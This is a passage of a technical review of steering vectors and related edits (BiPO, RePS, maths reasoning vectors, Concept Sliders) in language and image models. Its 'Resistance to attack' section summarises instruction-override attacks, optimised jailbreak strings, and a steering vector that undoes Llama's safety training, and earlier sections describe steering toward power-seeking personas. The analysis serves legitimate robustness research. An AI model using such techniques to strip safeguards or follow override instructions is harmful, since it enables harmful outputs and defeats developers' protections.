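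Another of their experiments suggests that the initial fine-tuning mattered a great deal. When they skipped it and took the difference from the untrained model under contrasting instructions, as Zou and colleagues had done, MT-Bench fell to 4.41, below simple fine-tuning. The strength also mattered, since changing it from 5 to 1 or 10 lowered the AlpacaEval score to between 67% and 74% for both versions, well below DPO.

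### Training one vector on preference pairs

In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a steering vector on preference pairs after noticing a problem with contrastive activation addition, which takes its vector from the activation at an answer letter. In one test, they filled in the answer letter for keeping a buried hoard of gold secret and added the wealth-seeking vector. Llama 2-7B-Chat still went on to recommend honesty, so the activation at the letter evidently did not represent what the model would do next.

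Their method, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), trains on complete answers instead. For a target answer y⁺ and an opposite answer y⁻, the loss is

−log σ(dβ[log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))]),

where p is now the probability after adding dv to the activations at one layer. This is DPO's loss with two changes. Training adjusts only the 4,096 numbers in v, and d is randomly 1 or −1. When d is −1, the program subtracts the vector and trains it to favour the opposite answer, so the same vector learns to work in both directions.

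Cao and colleagues trained each persona or hallucination vector on 307 to 700 pairs. GPT-4 rated the steered answers from 1 to 4. Adding the power-seeking vector raised Llama 2's average rating from 1.67 to 2.38, and subtracting it lowered the average to 1.20. The four persona vectors changed MMLU accuracy by no more than half a percentage point.

The comparison of BiPO with DPO covered only power-seeking and used 100 test questions. Both methods learned from the same dataset, but BiPO's steering vector was trained for 20 passes and DPO's add-on, a rank-8 LoRA, for two. In the reported results, the vector moved the behaviour over a wider range, and scaling or reversing the LoRA did not give similar control. But DPO had trained the LoRA in only one direction, so adding a second LoRA trained on the reversed preferences would have made the comparison fairer. The result supports using BiPO as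 an adjustable control for one trait, without retraining for each level.

### Dropping the reference model

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, argue that BiPO keeps the steered model too close to the original. Steering often asks for answers that the original model finds very unlikely, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge in reply to a programming question. Their objective, reference-free preference steering (RePS), compares the two answers directly:

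Δ⁺ = w × (log p(y⁺) / length of y⁺) − (log p(y⁻) / length of y⁻).

Here y⁺ contains the concept and y⁻ is an ordinary answer. The weight w is the larger of 1 and log p₀(y⁻) − log p₀(y⁺). If the unedited model gives the ordinary answer a log probability of −120 and the concept answer −150, w is 30. The unedited model therefore still affects training through w, despite the method's name, but the loss no longer keeps the edited model close to it.

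A second term, Δ⁻, swaps the answers. The program removes any positive component along v from the activations, and the ordinary answer should then become more likely. Training minimises

−log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻).

Wu and colleagues tested this on *AxBench* with 72 training pairs per concept. They gave every combination of objective and edit the same number of tuning runs, 72 on the smaller models and 168 on the larger ones, so this is the fairest of the comparisons between training objectives. The table shows scores out of 2. For the Gemma 2 models, it shows results from the layer where the vectors worked better.

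| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| BiPO vector | 0.199 | 0.217 | – | – |
| Vector trained only on concept answers | 0.663 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| RePS vector | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| RePS LoRA | 0.798 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |

The preference objective raised the vector's score by 13–14% on the Gemma 2 models but only 1–3% on the Gemma 3 models. On the three largest models, the RePS vector scored about 82–83% as high as a prompt. BiPO did badly throughout, which fits Wu and colleagues' argument, although the concepts they tested are much less natural in an answer than Cao and colleagues' personas.

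This isn't evidence that RePS could replace DPO or RLHF. Wu and colleagues tested neither, and refer readers to Cao and colleagues' paper for a comparison with DPO. Most users also wouldn't want their "preferred" answers, because they bring up an unrelated concept. Both teams steered chat models that had already been through preference training, so their results show that a vector can adjust such a model, but not that a developer could skip the training.

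Newer methods train steering vectors in different ways. *Activation Steering Meets Preference Optimization* (2025) trains them with PPO, and *YaPO* (2026) learns a preference-optimised vector from a few SAE features.

### Several preferences at once

Users usually want several things from an assistant at once. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (July 2026), Subbiah, Hall and McKeown tested whether vectors for separate preferences can be combined. They made 36 vectors for writing preferences, such as a formal tone or the use of emojis, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They followed the method used for persona vectors, with general questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee.

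Even on questions of this kind, some preferences were much easier to steer than others. The easiest on both models included bullet points, capitals for emphasis, and formal and informal tone. Rhymes and screenplay format were among the hardest. A rhyme depends on particular words at the ends of lines, while a constant vector pushes every word in the same direction.

Subbiah and colleagues then used the vectors for summaries and emails. Trait expression often fell, especially in summaries. Second-person writing and headers transferred poorly on both models, while tweet style became stronger. Subbiah and colleagues plot the change for each trait but give no average. They also switched from GPT-4.1 mini scoring on a 0–100 scale to GPT-4o scoring from −2 to 2, so part of an apparent drop may come from a stricter judge.

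Subbiah and colleagues used the same judge when they combined two vectors on the original kind of question. The table shows average trait expression out of 100, the change from using each vector alone, and coherence. They regard a coherence score below 75 as somewhat incoherent.

| Way of combining | Qwen trait | Change | Coherence | Llama trait | Change | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
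| Remove the overlap, then add | 46.8 | −28.5 | 36.8 | 56.5 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Use different layers | 49.9 | −26.6 | 40.5 | 53.0 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average at tuned strengths | 45.4 | −29.9 | 47.9 | 52.3 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 36.5 | −40.1 | 97.0 | 46.2 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 56.4 | −20.1 | 75.9 | 49.2 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Geometry explains much of this trade-off. Suppose there are n vectors, one per trait, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Adding them all at strength α moves the activation by α along each trait's vector, but by √n × α in total, or 2α for four vectors. Averaging them reduces the total movement to α/√n, but also reduces the movement along each vector to α/n. For four vectors, these are α/2 and α/4.

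The results with up to four vectors on summaries and emails fit this pattern. As Subbiah and colleagues added vectors, the equal-length averages stayed coherent and became more so, while the other methods became incoherent. Trait expression fell with every method, and with four vectors most methods scored zero or below. A higher strength might help the averages, but a developer would have to search for a new strength each time the number of preferences changed.

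Cao and colleagues had a better result with BiPO. Adding the power-seeking and wealth-seeking vectors together raised the power-seeking score from 2.38 to 2.67 and the wealth-seeking score from 1.89 to 2.30. These traits are similar, so each vector may have strengthened the other's effect. A less obviously related pair also worked, but Cao and colleagues do not report whether the answers stayed coherent.

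Subbiah and colleagues' study shows that combining separate vectors doesn't necessarily produce a generally better assistant. They did not test prompting or DPO, so their study doesn't show whether either would handle four preferences better. A more promising approach is to train vectors directly on a general reward. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) did this for an image generator, and raters showed no clear preference between its pictures and those of a model whose weights were trained with reinforcement learning. Neither Cao and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues ran a similar test of general helpfulness.

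### Resistance to attack

Like Bao and colleagues, Wu and colleagues found that vectors usually withstand users' attempts to override a model's instructions better than prompts do. They tested 20 rules about what an answer must not contain, with users telling the model to ignore its system prompt. On Gemma 3 27B, a RePS vector scored 0.734 out of 2, compared with 0.275 for a system prompt placed before the request. Larger models that relied on the prompt were more vulnerable because they also followed the attacker's instructions better. On Gemma 2 9B, the vector scored 0.952 at layer 20 but 0.518 at layer 31, slightly below the prompt's 0.561.

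Cao and colleagues' test is closer to a comparison with preference training, because Llama 2-7B-Chat had already been trained to refuse harmful requests. It refused all the requests when they were sent unaltered, but answered 16% when an attacker added an optimised string of text. Subtracting a BiPO vector cut this to 0%. But the attack strings were optimised against the unedited model, and an attacker who knew about the vector could look for new ones. Adding the same vector made the model answer 73% of the harmful requests without any attack string, so anyone who controls the activations can undo much of its safety training.

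Bao and colleagues' most resistant vectors also reduced accuracy outside arithmetic, and preference training made the loss worse. On Gemma 2 9B, these vectors lowered accuracy on a short version of MMLU from 74.0% to 41.3%, while similar vectors trained only on concept answers lowered it to 54.2%. A firm would therefore want to apply such a vector only to suspicious requests.

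## Whether a trained edit adds ability or only brings it out

Preference-trained vectors mostly make a model more or less willing to do something it can already do. It is less clear whether this is also true of maths, where researchers have trained one vector per layer and raised scores by more than 70 percentage points, from almost no right answers to nearly three in four. Many of these researchers think the model already had the skill, even though such a large gain makes it seem to have learned something. ITI's developers similarly thought LLaMA knew answers that it didn't give.

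### What each view predicts

Elicitation and new ability lead to different expectations in at least four kinds of test.

| Test | If the edit only elicits | If the edit adds ability |
|---|---|---|
| New facts | The edited model can't answer questions about facts invented after its training | It can, even when the questions use new wording |
| Unfamiliar tasks | Scores rise only where the unedited model sometimes succeeds | Scores also rise where it never succeeds |
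| Repeated sampling | The unedited model finds the same answers if it gets enough tries | Some answers stay out of its reach |
| Transfer between models | The edit also helps related models that share the ability | The edit may help only the model that researchers trained it on |

Transfer is the weakest of these tests, because a related model might also be able to use new information stored in a vector.

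Repeated sampling can reveal a lot of ability that a low score misses. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁴) of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Training that raises the success rate to 80% makes the model far more useful, but the model could already solve the problem.

### One vector per layer

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained only one vector per layer, added to the residual stream at the end of the layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, this means training 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 parameters, or about 0.0016% as many as the model has.

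They trained the vectors by reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program gives a solution a reward of 1 if it has the correct answer in a marked box and 0 if it doesn't. Each solution then counts towards the update in proportion to

reward − average reward for that problem.

If 4 of 16 solutions are right, each right one counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, each counts zero and the vectors don't change. Training can therefore build only on solutions the model already sometimes produces, so it is more likely to bring out ability the model has than to add to it. This isn't guaranteed, because a model that improves on easy problems may later solve harder ones.

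The table shows average accuracy over eight attempts per problem, in per cent, with training and test problems from the same collection.

| Test | Model | Untrained | All weights | LoRA | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 78.9 | 76.5 | 73.8 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 86.5 | 85.4 | 79.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 76.5 | 74.2 | 70.4 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
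| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 44.5 | 53.7 | 51.4 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 70.4 | 69.4 | 65.3 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 27.4 | 24.3 | 22.1 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.4 | 50.8 |

The vectors never fell more than seven points behind full fine-tuning, and in one case they beat it by seven. Sinii and colleagues take this as support for the view that the untrained models already had the reasoning skills. But their conclusion rests on what they call a working assumption, that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already contains. Under that assumption, any gain from a vector counts as elicitation, so the scores can't test the assumption itself. They leave this conclusion out of the abstract of the published version and say instead that millions of adapter weights are unnecessary.

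Their results on unfamiliar problems are better evidence. Vectors trained on GSM8K's school problems helped almost as much on MATH as vectors trained on MATH. Llama-3.1-8B scored 22.8% on MATH with the GSM8K vectors and 22.1% with the MATH vectors. For the other three models, training on MATH was better by only 2 to 4 points. If training added the ability to do harder maths, training on the harder problems should have helped more.

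### How low the models really started

The near-zero starting scores exaggerate the effect of training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) tested three of the same untrained models with its own prompt and used another language model to judge the answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 51.9% on GSM8K instead of 0.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.6% instead of 1.1%. The untrained models could evidently solve many of these problems but rarely put the answer in the required box.

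On MATH, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.3% in Venhoff and colleagues' test, higher than it scored with either the vectors or full fine-tuning in Sinii and colleagues' 2025 experiment. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 66.5%, about the same as with the vectors. The two groups graded answers differently, and Venhoff and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token, while Sinii and colleagues averaged over several attempts. We therefore can't work out exactly how much the vectors helped from these scores, but a large part of the reported gain must come from answering in the right format.

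Random sampling also lowers the starting score. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained vectors on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and averaged each model's accuracy over six sets of maths problems, including competition problems. The trained models in the table chose each token at random according to its probability.

| Setting | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
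|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random choice of tokens | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Untrained, most probable token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| All weights trained | 43.8 | 26.4 |

Always picking the most probable token closes about 70% of the gap between the untrained Llama and the version with vectors, and about 37% for Qwen. Reinforcement learning therefore helped partly by making the models less random, which an engineer can do by changing one setting.

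### Starting an answer with "To"

Sinii and colleagues also trained a vector at one layer at a time to find out how the vectors work. The last layer is the easiest to interpret because no later layer processes the result, so a vector there only makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. On Qwen, the last-layer vector alone raised average accuracy from 14.3% to 29.4%, just over half the gain from training all the weights.

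The last-layer vector's largest effect was to make the model start its answer with "To", as in "To solve this problem". The researchers then removed the vector and put "To" at the start of the answer. The unedited model's accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. On Llama, the vector favoured "Step" as the first word, and starting the answer with it also helped, though less. When Llama always took the most probable token, starting with "Step" worked better than the vector, perhaps because the vector also disturbed every later token.

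The word "To" contains no mathematics, so this part of the gain is clearly elicitation. Having Qwen always take the most probable token also helps, bringing the untrained model to about 35%. Together, the word and this decoding setting close roughly three-quarters of the gap to the full set of vectors, without any training.

The remaining gain is harder to explain. A vector at the second-to-last layer also favoured "To", as well as new lines, the symbols that begin Python comments, and words about process such as "calculations". Vectors in the middle layers did better, reaching up to 40.1% on Qwen, but Sinii and colleagues haven't worked out how.

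Moving vectors between related models gave mixed results. Vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. From base Llama to instruction-tuned Llama the figure was 74%, and in the other direction it was 28%. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B worse. Models with the same origin share some, but not all, of what the vectors rely on.

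### Training without correct answers

If a model improves without anyone telling it which answers are correct, the information must have come from the model. In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) trained vectors without giving the model correct answers. The model answered each problem 32 to 64 times, and they treated the most common answer as correct. A solution got a reward of +1 if it agreed with that answer and −1 otherwise. They trained one vector in each of 28 layers, 100,352 numbers in all.

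This works when the model favours the right answer. Let Δ be the probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. If Δ is above zero and there are K possible answers, then after G attempts

P(the vote is wrong) ≤ (K − 1) × exp(−GΔ²/2).

With 64 attempts, five possible answers and a lead of 0.4 for the most likely answer, the chance that the vote picks a different one is at most 4 × exp(−5.12), or about 2.4%. If the leading answer is wrong, voting makes that answer more likely to be chosen, and training reinforces the mistake.

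Vakada and colleagues trained and tested on the same 500 MATH problems. The table compares their vectors with simple voting and with training on the correct answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one answer | 45.9 | 56.0 |
| Untrained, most common of many answers | 73.4 | 65.5 |
| Vectors, trained on the model's votes | 76.7 | 79.5 |
| Vectors, trained on correct answers | 75.5 | 77.3 |
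| All weights, trained on the model's votes | 77.0 | 83.8 |
| All weights, trained on correct answers | 87.9 | 85.1 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, voting over the untrained model's answers gives 27.5 of the 30.8 points that the vectors gained. The right answer was usually the model's most common answer already, and training mainly taught it to give that answer on the first try. More than half of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain needs another explanation, since the vectors beat voting with the untrained model by 14 points. Voting can become more accurate as training goes on, so the model may have built on its own progress.

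The correct answers made no clear difference to the vectors, even though these were the answers to the test questions. With the same answers, training all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B raised its score by another 11 points. We can't tell whether the model learned better maths or partly memorised the answers. Either way, it learned something that the vectors did not, which is what we would expect if the vectors only bring out existing ability. The difference was only 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so this evidence comes mainly from one model.

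The vectors also improved results on 4,500 other MATH problems, so they had not just memorised the 500. Vakada and colleagues measured a gain of 24.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, to 70.9%, and 22.9 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to 75.4%.

Vakada and colleagues also trained vectors for questions about images and sound, and examined the causes of the gains. On an audio test, two-thirds of a 3.5-point improvement came from one type of question, which asked how many words contained a certain stressed or unstressed sound. The edited model's explanations didn't support its answers, and it seems to have learned that smaller numbers were more often right. On 49 questions about the age gap between two people in a photo, another edited model always answered zero. A higher score can therefore come from a shortcut learned in training rather than from a hidden ability or a useful new one.

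### A hybrid of two models

Venhoff and colleagues propose a more specific form of elicitation. They think a base model can already carry out the individual steps of good reasoning, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and that reinforcement learning mostly teaches it when to use them. They tested this by building a hybrid of a base model and a "thinking" model, a version of the base model trained to write long chains of reasoning.

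1. Average the thinking model's activations over each sentence of its reasoning, and train an SAE on the results. Its dictionary has only 5 to 15 entries, so each one has to stand for a broad kind of move. Another language model names each entry from example sentences.
2. Train one steering vector for each entry in the base model, along with a small network that sets the strength. This training uses only the places where the two models would choose different next tokens, and it makes the base model more likely to choose the thinking model's token.
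3. Run both models on a new problem. If they agree on the next token, keep it. If they disagree, use the thinking model's activation to select an entry, add the matching vector to the base model, and let the base model choose the token.

They measured success by

recovery = (hybrid's score − base model's score) / (thinking model's score − base model's score).

The table gives some of the results on 500 MATH problems. The Open-Reasoner-Zero models were trained only with reinforcement learning. The R1-Distill models learned by imitating solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. QwQ-32B was trained first by imitation and then with reinforcement learning.

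| Thinking model | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Over three sets of maths problems, recovery averaged 76% for the four models trained only with reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for models trained by imitation, but that average includes QwQ-32B. The four R1-Distill models alone average 8.5%. The models in the last two Qwen rows and Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B all start from Qwen2.5-32B, so the difference between one hybrid's gain of 21 points and the others' gains of about 5 can't be due to the base model.

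Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning organises the moves that the base model already has, while imitation teaches new ones. They admit that the low recovery after imitation could instead mean their vectors were poor. The 76% average includes weaker results for the larger models trained only with reinforcement learning. The 7B and 32B hybrids recovered between 49% and 60% of the gap on the two sets of MATH problems, which leaves a good part of the training's effect unexplained.

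The thinking model may also pass more than timing to the hybrid, because it reads the whole problem and helps choose where to steer, which vector to use and how strongly to apply it. Venhoff and colleagues argue that this can't convey the answer because they steer only about 5–12% of tokens in these hybrids, using a handful of vectors. But if a solution has 500 tokens and 60 of them each get one of 15 vectors, the choice of vectors alone could carry up to 60 × log₂ 15 bits, or about 234, while a three-digit answer takes only 10. So the small number of steered tokens doesn't rule out a coded answer, though this probably isn't what happened, since the vectors weren't trained to send one.

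Their control experiments don't settle this either. Choosing the vectors at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and replacing them with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model. This shows that using the right vector at the right moment matters, but it would matter whether the thinking model supplied timing or part of the solution. The hybrid is useful only as an experiment, because anyone who can run it already has the better model.

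### A direction that works only after training

Backtracking is one of the behaviors that distinguish thinking models. The model stops, often with the word "Wait", and tries another approach. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) made R1-Distill models backtrack more or less often by adding or subtracting a difference-of-means vector. That result concerned how often the models backtracked, not their accuracy.

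Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, asked whether the backtracking direction existed before the training. They had GPT-4o mark where the 8B R1-Distill model backtracked in its written reasoning, then ran both that model and its base, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same text. For each model, they averaged the activations about 8 to 13 tokens before a backtrack and subtracted the average over comparable positions in all the text.

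The base model's direction and the thinking model's direction were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either one to the thinking model at layer 10 made it write "wait" and "hmm" more often, by about the same amount. But neither direction made the base model backtrack at any strength tested.

The representation existed before training, but the base model didn't use it to backtrack. Ward and colleagues say the thinking model repurposed it instead of learning from scratch. Training still had to connect the representation to backtracking, and steering couldn't make up for the missing connection. For a user, a model doesn't have a skill in any useful sense if no prompt or edit can get it to perform that skill, even if it has all the parts.

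This fits the hybrid experiment on the same pair of models, where steering vectors in Llama-3.1-8B recovered almost none of what R1-Distill 8B had learned. Both results involve imitation training, so they don't contradict the idea that reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities a model already has.

Ward and colleagues studied only this pair and describe the direction as one part of a mechanism they mostly don't understand. The direction was active throughout the text and didn't reliably predict where the model would backtrack. Random noise also made the thinking model write "Wait" more often, though much less than the direction did.

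### Eighteen tasks without gradient descent

Training a vector may bring out more than averaging activations does. Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, automated the averaging method and tried it on 18 tasks. The program gives a model multiple-choice questions and finds the ones the model gets wrong. In the version that uses only these mistakes, it subtracts the activations for the wrong answers from those for the right answers and averages the results. For example, if the model answers "London" when asked for the capital of France, the program subtracts the activations for the question followed by "London" from those for the question followed by "Paris". It then uses separate questions to choose a layer and strength. A full run took less than two minutes on average.

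The best versions raised accuracy by an average of 10.1 points on ten tests of social bias and 5.2 points on three tests of moral judgement. Cui and Chen also report a gain of 34.8 points on two "alignment" tests, TruthfulQA and sycophancy. That figure can't be right as it stands, because the reported starting accuracy and gain for sycophancy add up to more than 100% on all three models.

On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, which Cui and Chen call intelligence tasks, only one of the three models clearly improved. Each cell shows the starting accuracy, then the smallest and largest change in percentage points across three versions of the method.

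| Test | Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral | R1-Distill 8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 78%, +0.3 to +1.1 | 63%, +3.7 to +7.2 | 86%, no change |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 77%, −0.5 to −0.3 | 62%, +3.9 to +6.6 | 82%, −1 to 0 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 51%, +0.4 to +0.9 | 32%, +2.6 to +3.8 | 46%, +1 to +3 |

R1-Distill 8B started 20 to 23 points below Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the two science tests, although both come from the same base model. Its scores probably understated its ability in science, perhaps because it was trained for long reasoning and not for short multiple-choice answers. If so, the vector seems to have raised its scores by bringing out ability it already had, and the other two models had less unused ability to bring out.

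Averaging also explains why the method suits some tasks better than others. In the bias tests, the right answer is often that the text doesn't give enough information, and a vector can favour that choice on every question. Science questions share no such answer. The difference between "Paris" and "London" as answers doesn't help with a question about the nervous system, and averaging many unrelated differences mostly cancels them out.

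Cui and Chen suggest instead that their edit has too little freedom for reasoning tasks because it only changes one layer's bias. But the single-layer vectors in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* have the same freedom and raised maths scores a great deal. Training the vector on the model's own solutions seems to matter more. So does letting the model write out its reasoning, because a better first word can then improve everything that follows.

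### What a small edit can hold

Most of the maths results suggest that a trained edit brings out ability the model already has, but the edit's small size is not good evidence for this, because even a small edit can add information. In the *ReFT* paper's memory test, an edit of 4,097 numbers let LLaMA-7B reproduce up to 128 random tokens. LLaMA has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each random token carries about 15 bits, and 128 of them carry about 1,900. The model can't have learned a random sequence during pretraining, so the edit must have supplied it.

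Llama's maths vectors contain 131,072 numbers, 32 times as many as the vector that stored the random sequence. If capacity grew in proportion, which is only a guess, they could hold about 61,000 bits. Recording which of 1,000 towns an imaginary person lives in takes about 10 bits, so the vectors would have room for thousands of such facts. But later layers would also have to pick out the fact needed to answer each question, whereas the random sequence always followed the same prompt.

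The assumption that a vector can only amplify what is already there is also doubtful. Take a single unit in a network that switches on when

a + b + c > 0,

where a and b are inputs that are either 0 or 1, and c is a constant. With c = −0.5, the unit switches on if either input is 1. With c = −1.5, it switches on only if both are. Changing the constant, which is all that a steering vector does, has turned "or" into "and". In a real model, thousands of units in later layers respond to the shifted activation, so training could in principle find combinations that compute something new.

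LoReFT can do still more, because its edit depends on the activation. In the film-review example, the sour review's value along R was 0.6 and the glowing review's was 3.6. If W is −R and b is 4.2, LoReFT replaces each value x with 4.2 − x, so the sour review's value becomes 3.6 and the glowing review's becomes 0.6. A fixed vector can't swap them, because it would have to add 3 to one and subtract 3 from the other.

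A LoReFT edit can work as a small lookup table. If the activations for 4,096 different prompts are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then a single row of W can give each prompt any value we choose. That might be enough to mark each of 4,096 invented statements as true or false. Evidence that fixed vectors only bring out existing abilities therefore doesn't apply to LoReFT. However, LoReFT's weak arithmetic scores in 2024 suggest that training doesn't always use this capacity well.

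Edits of equal size can also give different results. Vakada and colleagues trained three kinds of edit on Qwen2.5-7B, each with 100,352 parameters, using the model's own votes. The vectors reached 76.7% on MATH and LoRA reached 69.3%. A form of ReFT without a constant term averaged 67.0%, but its three runs varied widely because accuracy often collapsed late in training.

They suggest that how well an edit trains depends on how much of the full gradient it can use. The gradient measures how changing each number in the model would affect the reward. Suppose it is (3, 4, 0) for a model with three numbers. An edit that can change only the second number has access to 4² = 16 units of "gradient energy", while one that can change only the third has access to none, although both have one parameter. Across nine layers with 3,584 trainable numbers each, the ranking by gradient energy closely matched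 the ranking by accuracy after training, with a correlation of 0.92. Gradient energy therefore helps predict which small edits will train well, but a high value doesn't show whether an edit adds an ability or brings out one the model already had.

A test with invented facts would show more clearly whether an edit adds ability or only brings it out. Researchers could make up the properties of a fictional metal, train an edit on them, and then ask the model questions that reword the facts or combine two of them. For reasoning, they could keep only the problems that the untrained model fails in all of a thousand attempts with a good prompt, and check whether the edited model solves any of them. The average over eight attempts that Sinii and colleagues reported in 2025 doesn't distinguish problems the untrained model rarely solves from problems it can't solve at all.

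## Editing concepts in image generators

Like language models, image generators have weights and activations, and researchers can adjust single concepts in them, such as age, a smile or the lighting. Concept Sliders, a well-known method for this, has the same goal as activation steering but changes the weights instead of the activations. Someone who wants a portrait to look ten years older can judge the edit by looking at the picture, whereas researchers mostly judge edits to language models by test scores, which can hide where a gain came from.

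### From noise to a picture

Most of these generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from damaged pictures. During training, a program mixes each picture with random noise:

noisy value = √a × clean value + √(1 − a) × noise

Here a ranges from 1 (a clean picture) to 0 (pure noise). If a is 0.64, a pixel with brightness 0.5 and a noise value of 1 becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. The network receives the noisy picture, the step number and usually a text prompt, and learns to predict the noise. If it correctly predicts 1, the program can recover the pixel as (1.0 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5.

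To make a picture, the program starts from pure noise and runs the network many times, using each prediction to remove a little of the noise. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, does this on a compressed version of the picture that a second network expands at the end. The prompt influences the picture through cross-attention, which passes information from the words to each part of the picture.

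An engineer can therefore adjust a concept in the encoded prompt, the weights, the activations or the predicted noise.

### Training a slider

In *Concept Sliders*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) start from contrasting prompts. For an age slider, these could be "person", "old person" and "young person". The unedited model predicts the noise in the same noisy picture under each prompt, and the program calculates

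target = noise for "person" + η × (noise for "old person" − noise for "young person").

Suppose the three predictions for one value are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, and η is 2. The target is 0.5 + 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.9. Training adjusts a LoRA add-on until the model predicts 0.9 when the prompt is just "person".

A single pair of prompts can pick up unwanted associations, so Gandikota and colleagues repeat the subtraction with a list of attributes that should stay the same. For age, they add the name of a race to both the "old" and "young" prompts, repeat this for several races, and sum the differences.

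After training, the user sets the strength α:

W′ = W + αBA

A higher α makes the person look older, and a negative α makes them look younger. The slider's effect on each layer's output depends on the picture and the denoising step, unlike that of a fixed steering vector.

The program also leaves the slider off for the first few steps, when the picture's layout forms. On a scale from 1,000 (the start) to 0 (the finished picture), switching the slider on between 750 and 850 best balanced a strong edit with a stable layout.

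Some concepts are hard to put into words, so Gandikota and colleagues also train sliders on before-and-after pictures. The LoRA add-on learns to reproduce the "before" pictures at negative strength and the "after" pictures at positive strength. An eye-size slider trained this way increased the average eye area in faces by a factor of 2.75.

### Effects on the target and the rest of the picture

Gandikota and colleagues compared sliders with two prompt-based methods. Prompt-to-Prompt adds a word such as "old" to the prompt and uses cross-attention to preserve the layout. Composition starts with the ordinary prompt and adds the noise prediction for "old person" partway through generation. In the table, the first number in each cell is the gain in CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches a description. The second is LPIPS, which measures how much the edited picture differs visually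 from the original, so lower is better.

| Concept | Prompt-to-Prompt | Composition | Slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.10 / 0.15 | 3.14 / 0.13 | 3.93 / 0.06 |
| Hair | 3.45 / 0.15 | 5.14 / 0.15 | 5.59 / 0.10 |
| Sky | 0.43 / 0.15 | 1.55 / 0.14 | 1.56 / 0.13 |
| Rust | 7.67 / 0.25 | 6.67 / 0.18 | 7.60 / 0.09 |

The slider's main advantage is that it changes the rest of the picture less. For rust, it affected the target about as much as Prompt-to-Prompt did, but its LPIPS was about a third as high. For the sky, it was nearly tied with composition.

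The age slider also changed the person's apparent race or gender in about 10% of pictures, compared with 33% for Prompt-to-Prompt and 38% for composition. Without the list of attributes to preserve, the slider's rate rose to 36%. Training full weight changes instead of a low-rank add-on raised the rate to 19% and LPIPS from 0.06 to 0.23, so the low-rank limit seems to help keep the edit precise.

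These scores measure each slider at only one strength, so they are weak evidence of how well it works across its range. *FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, 2025) gives examples in which the slider with the higher CLIP gain looks worse, because the picture barely changes over part of the range and then changes abruptly.

### Sliders without training

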